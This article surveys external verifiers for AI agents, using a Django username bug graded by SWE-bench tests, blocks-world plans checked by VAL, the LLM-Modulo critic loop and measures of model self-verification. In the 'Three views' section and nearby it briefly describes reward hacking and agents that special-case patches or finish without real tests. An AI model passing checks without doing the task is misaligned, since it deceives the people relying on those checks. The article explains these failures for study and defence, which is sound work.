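# External Verifiers and Ground-Truth Checks in AI Agents

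## How AI agents use tests and other outside checks

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal using software tools. It may read files, run commands, edit code or steer a robot arm, and it chooses each step based on the result of the previous one. Agents make mistakes, and an agent's report that it has finished is weak evidence that it has. Developers therefore add checks that do not depend on the model's own assessment, such as a compiler that rejects malformed programs, or a validator that steps through a plan and stops at the first illegal move.

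A *verifier* is anything that accepts or rejects a proposed solution. An *external verifier* bases its verdict on something other than the judgement of the model that produced the solution. In *self-verification*, a model judges whether its own answer is correct. In *intrinsic self-correction*, it also revises the answer, without a tool, label or other outside feedback. Researchers disagree about how much external verifiers add and whether a good enough model could do without them.

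### The agent loop and the places for a check

An agent is essentially a model inside a `while` loop. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) describes this *agent loop* as a cycle in which the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and chooses its next step until a stopping condition holds. The software around the model is the *harness*. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes tools, memory, permission limits, validators and sandboxes (sealed-off computers where a bad command does no lasting harm) among its parts. The harness also controls when to check the work and whether to accept it.

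*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop between an agent and its environment in the notation of reinforcement learning. At step $t$ the environment, such as a code repository, is in a state $s_t$ that the agent cannot see directly. The agent has a history $h_t$ of every action $a$ it has taken and every observation $o$ and score $r$ it has received, including the newest observation. It picks its next action with probability $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$. Once work has begun, the agent therefore learns about the repository only through $o$ and $r$. Running a patch adds to them, while rethinking the patch does not, though it may still reveal a mistake that the model could have noticed the first time.

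An agent can use a check as feedback while it works. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) splits this feedback into four stages: execute the action, observe the result, compare it with the intent, and correct any discrepancy. The observation matters most, and it has to come through a different code path from the one that produced the result. For example, an agent that writes a spreadsheet formula won't find an error by rereading its own instruction, but it may find one by reopening the saved file and reading the computed value.

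The harness can also use a check as a gate, accepting the work only once the check passes. In the design of *VReAct* (2026), a controller enforces each verdict, so the agent cannot proceed past a rejection. *Bounded Loops* (2026) goes further and excludes the worker's own claim to be finished from the completion procedure.

The third use of a check is to select among several attempts. The harness either collects candidate solutions and uses the check to choose one, or generates new attempts until one passes, which is called *resampling*. The fourth use is outside the loop, as a reward in training. Developers run the check on a model's attempts and adjust the model so that passing attempts become more likely.

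The same test suite can do all of these jobs, but its errors have different effects in each. Wrongly rejecting correct code during the work leads the agent to repair code that was fine, and doing so at the gate blocks a good solution. Wrong acceptances matter most in selection, because each extra attempt is another chance for a bad one to pass. Harness designers can also place checks at more specific points in a run, from the opening instructions to a rejected completion, as *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) does.

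### A bug fix, checked by tests

Two classes in Django, a Python framework for building websites, decide which usernames are valid. Both once used the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, meaning only one or more letters, digits or listed symbols. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Grosse reported that `$` in Python matches not only at the end of a string but also just before a final line break. So "joe" followed by a newline counted as a valid username. Grosse proposed `\Z`, which matches only at the very end, and Django now ships both patterns as `^[\w.@+-]+\Z`.

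This bug became a task in SWE-bench, a benchmark that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, built from 2,294 real GitHub issues. The agent gets the bug report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to produce a patch. Two groups of tests then grade the patch, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives the labels that stuck:

- FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass once someone has fixed the bug.
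- PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after, and show that the patch has not broken something unrelated.

In SWE-bench, a patch has to pass two groups of tests. Jimenez and colleagues found the first group mechanically. They ran the developers' new tests on the old code, ran them again after adding the rest of the developers' change, and kept a task only if at least one test went from fail to pass. The second group, a median of 51 further tests per task, covers existing behaviour. This design remains a clear example of using tests to accept or reject a patch, partly because the tests are hidden from the model. SWE-bench is becoming outdated as a benchmark, though, and OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* recommends SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, for now.

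The newline test in the current version of the test file, Debian's *test_validators.py* for Django 4.2, gives each username validator a list of forbidden names and passes only if the validator raises an error for every one. The list includes "trailingnewline" plus a line break. With the old pattern, the bracketed part matches the fifteen letters and `$` matches before the line break, so the validator raises no error and the test fails. With the new pattern, `\Z` does not match because the line break is left over, so the validator raises its error and the test passes. The same test also includes names the validator must accept, such as "joe", so a patch that rejected everything would fail too. Other tests in the file check behavior that a patch to the username pattern should not change. One requires that "12345678" satisfy the default minimum password length and that "1234567" fall short.

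*Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) summarises how two real agents handled this task. Both made the same edit, changing the pattern to `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z` in both validator classes. System A wrote two test scripts that failed because Django's settings were missing, then a third that tried the patterns directly on a name with a trailing newline. The output showed that both validators rejected the name, and System A submitted its edit. System B compared the old and new patterns on names with and without the newline, made the edit, and ran the project's authentication tests. All 494 passed. It also ran a targeted test of the newline case.

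Both agents used an external check, in the sense that Python, not the model, produced the output. Agent A's final script was a weak check, because it would have printed the same output for a pattern that rejected every username. Agent B ran two complementary checks. The test suite had no newline case, so it would have passed with the bug still in place and could show only that nothing else had broken. The targeted test showed that the bug itself was fixed.

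If an agent had stripped the line break in the sign-up form and left the validators alone, the problem would seem to be gone from the website. But any other code that calls the validators would still accept the bad name, and the newline test would still fail because it calls them directly. Agents do make plausible mistakes when someone suggests them. In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) added confident but mistaken advice to SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the share that Claude Opus 4.8 solved fell from 90.0% to 75.5%.

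The *specification* is the explicit statement of what counts as correct, which a verifier checks work against. For this bug, Grosse's report gives the specification in words, and the tests restate part of it as lists of names. *Ground truth* is whether the task was really done, which here means whether Django sites now refuse such names and everything else works as before.

A *false positive* is a wrong solution that the verifier accepts. The older Debian's *test_validators.py*, for Django 1.11, lists four names that the ASCII validator must reject, but none ends in a newline, so the faulty pattern passes. Adding a test for "trailingnewline" plus a line break would catch that pattern, but a patch that rejected only that exact string would pass and still accept "joe" plus a line break. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that tests are rarely exhaustive,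 and researchers have since measured how often wrong patches pass.

A *false negative* is a correct solution that the verifier rejects. Johnson and Helm had a model write a rubric for this bug, one line of which requires the pattern `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z`. They used the rubric to summarise runs, not to grade them, but a grader who applied that line literally would have failed Django's own fix, which keeps `^` at the front, even though `^` and `\A` behave identically here. Real test suites also produce false negatives. OpenAI describes a scikit-learn task whose hidden test requires a deprecation warning with exact wording that the developers chose in a discussion the agent cannot read.

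Better tests can reduce both kinds of error. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends property tests, in which a program generates thousands of inputs to look for any that break a stated rule. For usernames, the rule might be that every accepted name contains only allowed characters. A generator that tried many names ending in a line break would soon expose the special-cased patch. Osmani also recommends differential tests, which run the old and new code on the same inputs. Here the two versions should give different results only for otherwise valid names that end in a line break.

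### A stacking plan, checked step by step

Tests check only a sample of behaviour. For some problems, a program can check every step of a solution, and planning is the standard example. Researchers describe planning problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a community standard that dates from 1998. One file, called the domain, lists the available actions, and a second gives the starting state and the goal.

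Take three blocks and a robot hand that holds one block at a time. Block C sits on A, and B stands beside them on the table. The goal is A on B and B on C. The action of picking a block up from the table looks like this:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (on-table ?x) (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x)
               (not (clear ?x)) (not (on-table ?x))
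               (not (hand-empty))))
```

"Clear" means nothing is on top of the block. The preconditions are facts that must be true before the action, and the effects are facts the action adds or deletes.

VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, describe, is a program that checks plans against such files. Its authors first built it for a planning competition whose entrants submitted several thousand plans. For simple actions like these the method comes down to set operations. If $S_i$ is the set of facts true before action $a_i$, VAL confirms that the preconditions of $a_i$ hold in $S_i$ and then computes

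$$S_{i+1} = (S_i \setminus \mathrm{del}(a_i)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a_i).$$

The plan is valid if every action passes its check in turn and the goal holds in the final state. In this domain, each action deletes exactly the facts it requires, so a single column can show both the required and the deleted facts.

| Step | Required, then deleted | Added | Blocks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unstack C from A | C on A, C clear, hand empty | holding C, A clear | A and B on table, C in hand |
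| 2. Put down C | holding C | C on table, C clear, hand empty | all three on table |
| 3. Pick up B | B on table, B clear, hand empty | holding B | A and C on table, B in hand |
| 4. Stack B on C | holding B, C clear | B on C, B clear, hand empty | B on C, A on table |
| 5. Pick up A | A on table, A clear, hand empty | holding A | B on C, A in hand |
| 6. Stack A on B | holding A, B clear | A on B, A clear, hand empty | A on B on C |

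Both goal facts hold at the end, and VAL accepts the plan. If the plan stopped after step 4, every action would still be legal, but VAL would reject it because A would not be on B.

A plausible shorter plan is to pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A, and stack it on B. The first two actions pass because B and C are both clear at the start, and they leave B on C and C on A. The third action requires A to be clear, but C is on top of it, so VAL rejects the plan at that step.

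VAL's output at that point depends on its settings. By default, it reports only that the plan has failed. A more detailed mode identifies the failed action, and a further one gives repair advice, in this case to make "A clear" true, without naming the actions that would do so. A verifier only needs to accept or reject a solution. The advice makes VAL a *critic* as well, a component that also identifies what is wrong with the solution. A critic can also be a model. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a model reviewing a program must submit a verdict, a written diagnosis and a small generator that prints an input on which the program should fail. An outside judge can then run the program on that input.

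A *sound verifier* never accepts a solution that violates the stated specification. If its code follows PDDL's rules, VAL is sound for the blocks problem because it checks every precondition of every step. The username tests are not sound for the rule "reject every name with a disallowed character" because they try only a few of the infinitely many such names.

But soundness guarantees only that a plan is correct according to the specification. Suppose block A is too heavy for the hand, and the domain file doesn't mention weight. VAL will accept the six-step plan because it is valid under the file, and the robot will fail at step 5. Richer files can prevent some of these failures. Fox and Long's *PDDL2.1* extended the language to time and resources, and Howey and colleagues used VAL to check plans for the Mars lander Beagle 2, including whether battery charge stayed above a minimum throughout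 an interval, though someone still had to write the power model.

### The common checks compared

Checks differ in what evidence they use, and the table sorts the usual ones by that.

| Check | What it observes | What it can miss | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Whether the code obeys the language's rules and builds | Any program that builds and does the wrong thing | Seconds to minutes of machine time |
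| Type checker | Whether kinds of value fit together, without running the code | Wrong values of the right type (both username patterns are text) | Seconds, plus the work of annotating code |
| Test suite | Behaviour on the inputs that the tests try | Untried inputs, unwritten requirements | Seconds to hours per run, plus writing and upkeep |
| Simulator | Consequences of actions in a model of the world | Differences between the model and the world | Heavy to build, moderate to run |
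| Plan validator | Every precondition, every effect and the goal | Facts that the domain file leaves out | Usually little per plan, but an expert must write the domain |
| Proof checker | Whether each step of a formal proof follows | A theorem that does not express what its author meant | Machine time, plus the labour of formal statement and proof |
| Model judge | The solution and whatever evidence the harness supplies | Plausible errors, including ones the judge would make itself | One or more model calls, with verdicts that may vary |
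| Human reviewer | The solution, set against knowledge of its purpose | Omissions, especially on a quick read | Scarce and slow expert time |

Agent loops tend to use simple, mechanical checks. Macedo classified by hand the fifty reusable agent loops in a public library, based on their main kind of check. Half relied on a deterministic check such as an exit code, and another fifth on a fixed rule such as a linter, a program that flags suspect code. Eleven relied on a model judge, and one on a human. These counts describe how people design loops and don't measure how well the loops work.

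A mechanical check gives repeatable results, but they can be wrong. *VReAct* notes that deterministic checks pass any work whose errors their rules don't cover. Someone also has to write the verifier, often before there is a solution to test it on. *Veritas* (2026), a system in which a coding agent writes the verifiers, treats this as a main source of failure. Checks also degrade over time, and *Bounded Loops* distinguishes two ways this happens. Stale gates reject legitimate work and draw complaints, while hollow gates still run but no longer constrain anything, which is worse because nobody notices that they have stopped working.

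Reviewers can fail in a different way, by skimming a patch that reads well and missing what it leaves out. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) describes an example from another Django task, in which an agent's patch omitted a case. The agent tried to run its own test, but the test runner found no tests to run, and the agent finished anyway. The official tests catch the omission.

Osmani warns that flaky tests, which fail at random, teach an agent to rerun them instead of fixing the code, and that slow tests lead it to test less often, which makes faults harder to locate. Model judges can still be worth using where no mechanical check exists. Osmani reports that in Anthropic's internal testing on generating structured files, a separate grader working from a rubric raised task success by up to 10 percentage points.

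### Three views

Researchers draw different lessons from this. Some hold that nobody should rely on a language model to certify its own output, and that a sound external verifier has to establish correctness. LLM-Modulo, a design in which a model proposes plans and external programs check them, follows this view. Others regard checking as a skill that models can learn in training, so that models could do much of the checking that outside tools do now. Still others start from cases like the heavy block and the special-cased newline. In their view, every check, internal or external, captures only part of what people want, and a capable agent under pressure to pass will find a way to do so without doing what the task intended, which is called *reward hacking*. These researchers disagree about a few questions that experiments or mathematics can address. Does a model learn anything by reviewing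 its own answer? Does a model that plans well still need a separate checker? How much does a passing test suite show, particularly after many attempts, and does a formal proof avoid the same problem? Since checks take time and make errors of their own, when should an agent face one, and who or what should run it?

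## The view that correctness must be checked outside the model

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who studies planning, and his colleagues argue that people should not rely on a language model to confirm that its own answers are correct. They describe a language model as a huge, unreliable memory. It is useful because it can suggest something plausible on almost any subject, but any guarantee of correctness has to come from outside it.

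### Retrieval and planning

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, calls what models do "approximate retrieval". A language model builds a likely continuation word by word from pieces of many texts, rather than returning an exact stored record as a database does. The result may match none of those texts, and the same process produces both new ideas and fluent mistakes.

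Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, add an argument based on response time. A model uses the same amount of computation for each word, however hard the question. When asked whether a theorem follows from a set of logical axioms, which no procedure can settle in every case, it will say yes or no as quickly as it answers anything else, so it can't have worked the answer out. This argument is weaker for a model that writes out many steps first, since such a model can use more computation on harder problems.

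Their main evidence comes from 600 block-stacking problems like the one above, in which they replaced the names of the actions and objects with unrelated words and left the rules unchanged. Standard planning programs have no trouble with the renamed problems because they use only the logical structure. OpenAI's GPT-4 went from solving 34.6% of the problems to solving one of the 600, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus went from 59.3% to none. Kambhampati compares this to the old interview question about why manhole covers are round, which may have tested reasoning the first time it was asked but now mostly tests whether the candidate has read the answer. The result is good evidence about the models of early 2024, though OpenAI's o1 solved about half of the renamed problems later that year.

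To explain why other researchers concluded that these models could plan, Kambhampati argues that planning requires both knowledge of the available actions and the ability to assemble them so that they don't interfere with each other. Models are good at the first part, which is enough for something like a "wedding plan" that nobody executes literally. A plan that must be executed literally can fail as the stacking plan above did, because a sensible step comes too early. When Kambhampati and colleagues relaxed the rules so that actions no longer interfered, models produced more workable plans.

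### Is checking easier than solving?

A common reply is that a model could still catch its own mistakes, because checking an answer is easier than finding one. Computer scientists make this idea precise with the class NP, which contains the problems whose solutions an algorithm can verify in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. One example is graph coloring, where the task is to color the points of a network so that no two linked points match. With $n$ points, $m$ links and $k$ colors, there are $k^n$ possible colorings to search, but checking one takes only $m$ comparisons.

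Kambhampati replies that this is a fact about algorithms, and that it helps only a system that actually goes through the $m$ links. When asked whether a coloring is valid, a system that retrieves approximately instead produces the kind of verdict that tends to follow such a question, so the number of comparisons doesn't affect how good that verdict is. Kambhampati and colleagues see no reason to expect the model's criticisms to be even roughly relevant unless its training included corrections as well as correct answers. Their experiments with GPT-4, in which self-critique made results worse, fit this prediction.

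Proponents of this view also have an explanation for the more encouraging results that others reported. Some came from tasks like improving essays, where no sound verifier exists and it is hard to tell whether the critique helped. In others, a simulator or the operating system was actually doing the checking. A person can also act as the verifier, by knowing the answer and telling the model to try again until it is right. Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic, similarly relied on his questioners' reactions.

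The reply defeats the inference from complexity theory, but it doesn't show that models check badly. A model could write out the comparisons one by one, or learn to check through training. Kambhampati and colleagues themselves allow that developers can train a model to verify plans if they give up soundness. How well a given model checks is therefore an empirical question.

External checking has a real advantage when an ordinary program does it. In *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*, Lee, Fischer and colleagues (2025) wrote programs that evaluate travel and meeting plans. They point out that being able to write such a program doesn't mean being able to produce a good plan.

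### The LLM-Modulo loop

Kambhampati and colleagues designed LLM-Modulo to put this division of labor into practice. They took the name from "satisfiability modulo theories", a technique in which a general logic solver works with specialized ones. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that shows each step.

The loop starts with a problem specification. For example, a traveler wants a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach in March 2022 for at most $1,400, and the prompt lists the available flights, restaurants and rooms. Real requests often leave things out, so in the full design the user and the model fill in the gaps before planning begins.

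The model then proposes a plan. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, picked a morning flight, a Ferris wheel ride and a room in Myrtle Beach listed in the benchmark's data as "Cozy Brooklyn Room".

Next, the plan must be in a form the checkers can read. VAL needs formal actions, while a budget checker needs a list of purchases. In the general design, a *reformulator*, usually a language model, translates the plan, and a format critic can confirm that the result is well formed. The Myrtle Beach example skips this step because the prompt asks for structured data directly. If the plan is translated, the guarantee covers the translated version, so that is the one to carry out.

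A bank of critics now examines the plan. Hard critics, which can be plan validators, simulators or unit tests, check correctness, including whether each action is possible, whether the timing works and whether resources run out. Soft critics assess style, whether a person would understand the plan and how well it fits the user's preferences. A language model can serve as a soft critic because nobody relies on it for a guarantee. For the Myrtle Beach plan, the critics found that the room required a longer stay and that the third day's breakfast was invalid or missing from the data.

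A controller collects the critics' feedback and writes the next prompt, which combines that feedback with the original request and the rejected plan. The feedback can range from a bare "no" to a full list of errors or a suggested repair. The controller can also vary the prompt to push the model toward a different kind of plan.

In the general design, the loop ends when all the hard critics agree. The travel implementations also required the common-sense critics to agree, and stopped after ten rounds without agreement. Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of this inner loop because repeated prompting would take too much of their time and bring back the Clever Hans problem.

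### What the critics guarantee and what the model contributes

Suppose critic $i$ accepts a plan only if it meets requirement $R_i$. The loop returns a plan $\pi$ only when all $n$ critics accept it, so

$$\text{the loop returns } \pi \;\Rightarrow\; R_1(\pi) \land R_2(\pi) \land \dots \land R_n(\pi).$$

This guarantee doesn't depend on the model, so it would still hold if a random text generator replaced the model. This is what Kambhampati and colleagues mean when they say that soundness comes from the critics.

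*Completeness* means finding a solution whenever one exists, and it depends on the range of plans the model can propose. If each independent attempt has probability $p$ of producing an acceptable plan, the chance of success within $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. For ten attempts, this is about 89% when $p = 0.2$ and about 1% when $p = 0.001$. When $p = 0$, the loop never returns a plan.

The early block-stacking results are consistent with this. With VAL as the critic and up to 15 rounds of feedback, Kambhampati and colleagues report that the model solved 82% of ordinary problems but only about 10% of the renamed ones. Every plan that VAL accepted was valid in both cases, but the model seldom produced a valid plan for the renamed problems.

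Feedback can also raise the success rate $p$ from one attempt to the next. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview with feedback on 110 long block-stacking problems. It solved 24% in one attempt and 98% within seven rounds. Seven independent attempts at a 24% average success rate would solve at most about 85%, so the feedback probably did more than give the model extra tries. On ten-city itineraries, the model improved from 4% to 15.5% in four rounds, about the most that retrying without feedback would achieve.

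The loop can't establish that a problem has no solution. If the goal is impossible, the critics reject every proposal until the budget runs out, as they might for a problem that is merely hard. Planning researchers can prove and certify that no plan exists, as *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) notes, but they use separate tools to do so.

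A more ambitious approach also relies on an outside checker for completeness. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), the model writes a program meant to solve every problem in a planning domain, along with a proof that it does, and a trusted verifier provides the guarantee.

### Who writes the critics

People have to define what counts as correct before the critics can check a plan. Kambhampati and colleagues divide this work into two tasks. An expert works with a language model once per domain to write down the actions, their preconditions and their effects, and the user helps fill in missing details of the request once per problem. The critics can then check any number of candidate plans without human help.

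Builders of older expert systems relied on a "knowledge engineer" to put specialists' knowledge into a form that a computer could use. Kambhampati suggests that a language model can largely take over that job by drafting the rules. This saves labor, but it makes the expert's review very important, since the plan validator VAL can't catch a rule that the draft leaves out.

Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, tested how well a model could write the critics. They gave GPT-4-Turbo each critic's purpose, the available functions and the plan format, and it wrote eight critics, including ones for budget, transport and restaurant variety. After small fixes to syntax and function calls, these worked as well as the existing ones. That is encouraging, but the researchers already had working critics to compare them with. A team starting on a new domain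 would have to find the errors some other way.

Later work has kept this dependence on a formal description. *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning* (2025) applies the LLM-Modulo idea to robots and requires a formal definition of each problem. *SokoBench* (2026) uses the name more loosely, for a system that solves Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes on a grid. A person wrote and verified the rules, the model describes each puzzle formally, and a conventional planner finds the solution. Kambhampati and colleagues had criticized a similar arrangement because it reduces the model to a translator and limits the system to problems that the planner's language can express and its search can handle.

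Running the loop also costs money. Valmeekam and colleagues spent $68 having o1-preview attempt 180 travel requests once and $432 on ten rounds with critics, which raised its success rate from 10% to 65%. But a checker can make a cheap model perform as well as a reasoning model. On a set of calendar problems, GPT-4o-mini with a checker and up to 50 rounds reached 97% for $2.48, while the reasoning model o1-mini reached 94% on its own for $2.70.

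### The travel and scheduling experiments of 2024

The first full implementation used TravelPlanner, a benchmark of travel requests with constraints such as budgets and room types. In May 2024, Gundawar and colleagues tested the implementation on the benchmark's 180 validation requests, supplying all the travel data in the prompt so that the model didn't have to search for it. GPT-4-Turbo solved 4.4% of the requests in a single attempt and 20.6% with up to ten rounds of criticism. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo went from 0% to 5%. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, prompting methods that have a model write out its reasoning or reflect on its failures had solved at most one request.

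They also tried each group of critics alone with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The common-sense critics gave 2.8% (five requests), the hard critics 1.6% (three) and the format critics 1.1% (two), compared with nine requests for all the critics together. Combining them seems to help, as one would expect, but the counts are too small to show much about which group matters most.

In November, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues extended the test to three tasks from a second benchmark, Natural Plan. Trip Planning involves finding a route between cities with fixed stays and limited flights, Meeting Planning involves scheduling a day to meet as many friends as possible, and Calendar Scheduling involves finding a time when everyone is free. The table gives the percentage solved in one attempt, then with up to ten rounds of LLM-Modulo.

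| Task | Requests | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 180 | 2.8 → 15.0 | 8.3 → 23.9 | 4.4 → 25.0 |
| Trip Planning | 1,600 | 6.2 → 12.1 | 3.4 → 40.0 | 39.4 → 47.0 |
| Meeting Planning | 1,000 | 32.8 → 51.9 | 49.1 → 59.8 | 57.1 → 69.5 |
| Calendar Scheduling | 1,000 | 36.9 → 61.6 | 56.1 → 83.3 | 72.9 → 88.8 |

Every model improved on every task with critics, though often not enough to be reliable. On the 200 hardest Trip Planning requests, with ten cities each, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 8 solved to 15, and GPT-4o-mini solved none with or without critics. When a model working alone fails, it returns a wrong itinerary in the same confident tone as a right one, whereas the loop returns nothing if no itinerary passes its critics.

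Gundawar and colleagues also varied the feedback. On calendar problems, GPT-4o-mini did worse when told only that a time didn't work than when given every error, but it did about as well with just the first error as with all of them. On TravelPlanner, they deleted rooms from the prompt once a critic had ruled them out. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 21.1% to 36.1%, while GPT-4o-mini's barely improved. GPT-4o's gain suggests that it had been wasting attempts on options that could never work.

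These experiments favor the loop because it gets up to ten attempts, while the baseline gets one. In tests by Lee and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 5.6% of TravelPlanner requests in one attempt and 55.6% when their checker could pick from up to 800 independent answers. With the same limit of 800, a method that also revised and recombined promising plans reached 95.6%. Passing the remaining requests to the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro solved them all. So repeated sampling against a good checker accounts for much of the gain, and using the feedback to revise plans adds a lot more.

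The critics were also the benchmarks' own scoring code, so the loop checked answers against the exact rules of the test, which a real travel agent wouldn't have. Gundawar and colleagues had to rewrite the Calendar Scheduling code because it accepted only one reference answer, even when a request had several valid times. With the original code, the loop would have rejected valid answers and sent them back to the model to fix.

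Meeting Planning carries the opposite risk. Gundawar and colleagues describe only one critic besides the format check, and it tests whether each meeting is feasible. A plan to meet just one friend would pass if that meeting were feasible, though the task is to meet as many friends as possible.

### When there is no complete checker

Few real tasks come with a sound checker for everything that matters, and those that do may not need a language model at all. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 block-stacking problems, with or without renaming, in about 0.12 seconds each on a personal computer. The framework can therefore seem only narrowly useful, because a planner is better when the specification is complete, and an incomplete specification provides only an incomplete guarantee.

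Kambhampati and colleagues agree that a conventional planner may be orders of magnitude more efficient on problems it can handle. But many problems don't fit the formal language that planners require. Critics are easier to combine than planners, because each can check one aspect of a proposal without searching for a whole solution. They note that programmers already work this way, because there is no ready-made solver for writing software.

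The paper's model for the incomplete case is NASA mission planning, where human and automated critics each issue a "no objection" certificate. A certificate means only that the plan is acceptable from one point of view, such as power use or communication windows, not that the mission will succeed. The paper argues that this is still far better than carrying out a plan that nobody has checked.

Passing every critic guarantees only that a plan meets the requirements those critics check. If a travel plan for Myrtle Beach passes them all, it stays within budget and uses listed flights and rooms, but nobody has checked whether the Ferris wheel is closed for repairs. Gundawar and colleagues can call every output "guaranteed correct" because the benchmark they use defines correctness as passing its list of checks. Outside a benchmark, someone has to decide what goes on the list. In their travel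 study, a language model proposed the types of critic, with light human supervision, and the loop of planning and checking cannot detect a missing one.

Adding critics also increases the share of good plans that are rejected. If ten critics each wrongly reject 2% of good plans, and their errors are independent, together they reject about 18%.

The position has also shifted as models have improved. The 2024 paper said flatly that language models can't plan. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, acknowledge large gains and attribute them to training that uses verifiers as a reward. They call this "train time LLM-Modulo", because it builds part of the verifier's signal into the model that proposes the answers. The resulting model makes better guesses but still can't guarantee correct answers, so they would keep the external check when the model is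 in use. Their explanation also weakens the original case against self-checking, which assumed a model with little training on corrections, because developers can use the same verifiers to train a model to judge answers.

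## The view that models can learn to check their own work

Several research groups treat checking as a skill that a model can pick up with practice, and have trained models to judge answers.

The idea starts from the common experience of noticing mistakes that would have been hard to avoid. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, give the example of a story about a quiet king who does all the work himself. A summary of the setting placed it in a medieval kingdom. But the story ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve", so the critique only has to point out that the setting is a video game. The OpenAI researchers trained language models on human examples of writing summaries and criticizing them. Larger models were better at finding flaws in their own summaries, even though those flaws were harder to find. They could also use the criticism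 to write better summaries, while small models' summaries didn't improve.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, proposed a measure of how well a model judges answers, based on what its verdicts are good for. A model $f$ answers each question many times, and a model $g$ scores the answers. A rule $w$ turns the scores into weights, in the simplest case 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. If $J(f)$ is the average accuracy of the original answers and $J(f[w(\hat{u}_g)])$ is the accuracy after weighting by $g$'s scores $\hat{u}_g$, the *generation-verification gap* is

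$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]) - J(f).$$

When $f$ and $g$ are the same model, the gap is what the model gains from its own verdicts.

Suppose a model answers one question 100 times and gets it right 60 times. Then it judges each answer, accepting 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. That leaves 54 right answers and 16 wrong ones, so accuracy among the accepted answers is 54/70, or about 77%, and the gap is 17 percentage points. In general, if a share $p$ of the answers is right and the model accepts a share $t$ of right answers and $e$ of wrong ones,

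$$\mathrm{gap} = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)e} - p,$$

which is positive for any $p$ between 0 and 1 as long as $t > e$. A model that accepted 90% of everything would give the correct verdict 58 times out of 100 and still have a gap of zero. And if the model never gets the question right, there is nothing for the filter to find.

Song and colleagues also define a *relative gap*, which divides each question's gain by the room left for improvement and averages the result over questions. The relative gap in the example is 17/40, or about 43%. They prefer this measure for comparing models because a model that is already 99% accurate can gain only one percentage point, and its remaining mistakes are probably subtle.

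### Which models gain from their own verdicts

In a December 2024 paper, Song and colleagues tested base models (models without chat training) from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered every problem in GSM8K, a grade-school math dataset, 128 times and judged each answer once. Some verdicts were multiple-choice and used the probability the model assigned to the word "Correct". For others, the model wrote out its reasoning before giving a score or a yes or no.

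They conclude that small models can't improve themselves. The smallest, Qwen-1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, solved 11% of the problems, and its gap ranged from −3.7 to +0.4 points depending on the method. The evidence for other small models is more mixed. Qwen-2 of the same size gained less than one point from reasoned verdicts, but with multiple-choice verdicts it gained 4.6 points at one setting and lost 6.6 at another.

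The gap varied less with reasoned verdicts than with multiple-choice ones. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5, changing the cutoff for multiple-choice verdicts moved the gap from +2.4 to −5.6, while the reasoned methods all produced gaps between 1.7 and 2.0.

With reasoned scores, the relative gap also grew with the compute used for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. In the Llama-2 family, it rose from 0.4% at 7 billion parameters to 1.8% at 13 billion and 12.2% at 70 billion. Song and colleagues conjecture that each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount to the relative gap. This trend is encouraging for the view that larger models will need less outside help, but the absolute gap did not show it, and it disappeared in the chat-trained Qwen models.

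Sudoku is a better test of the claim that checking is easier than solving, because checking a filled grid takes a few simple comparisons. On four-by-four puzzles, filtering its own answers raised the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2's accuracy from 8.8% to about 26%, while the 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing. Kambhampati was right that an easy checking procedure doesn't help a model that can't carry it out, but a large enough model could carry it out. Song and colleagues suspect that most models' pretraining data included examples of people checking math but very few of people checking a sudoku.

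### Recognizing a fact before being able to recall it

The gap was negligible on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, where filtering changed the accuracy of the Qwen-2 models by less than one point. Song and colleagues reason that a model either knows a fact or doesn't, so checking adds little.

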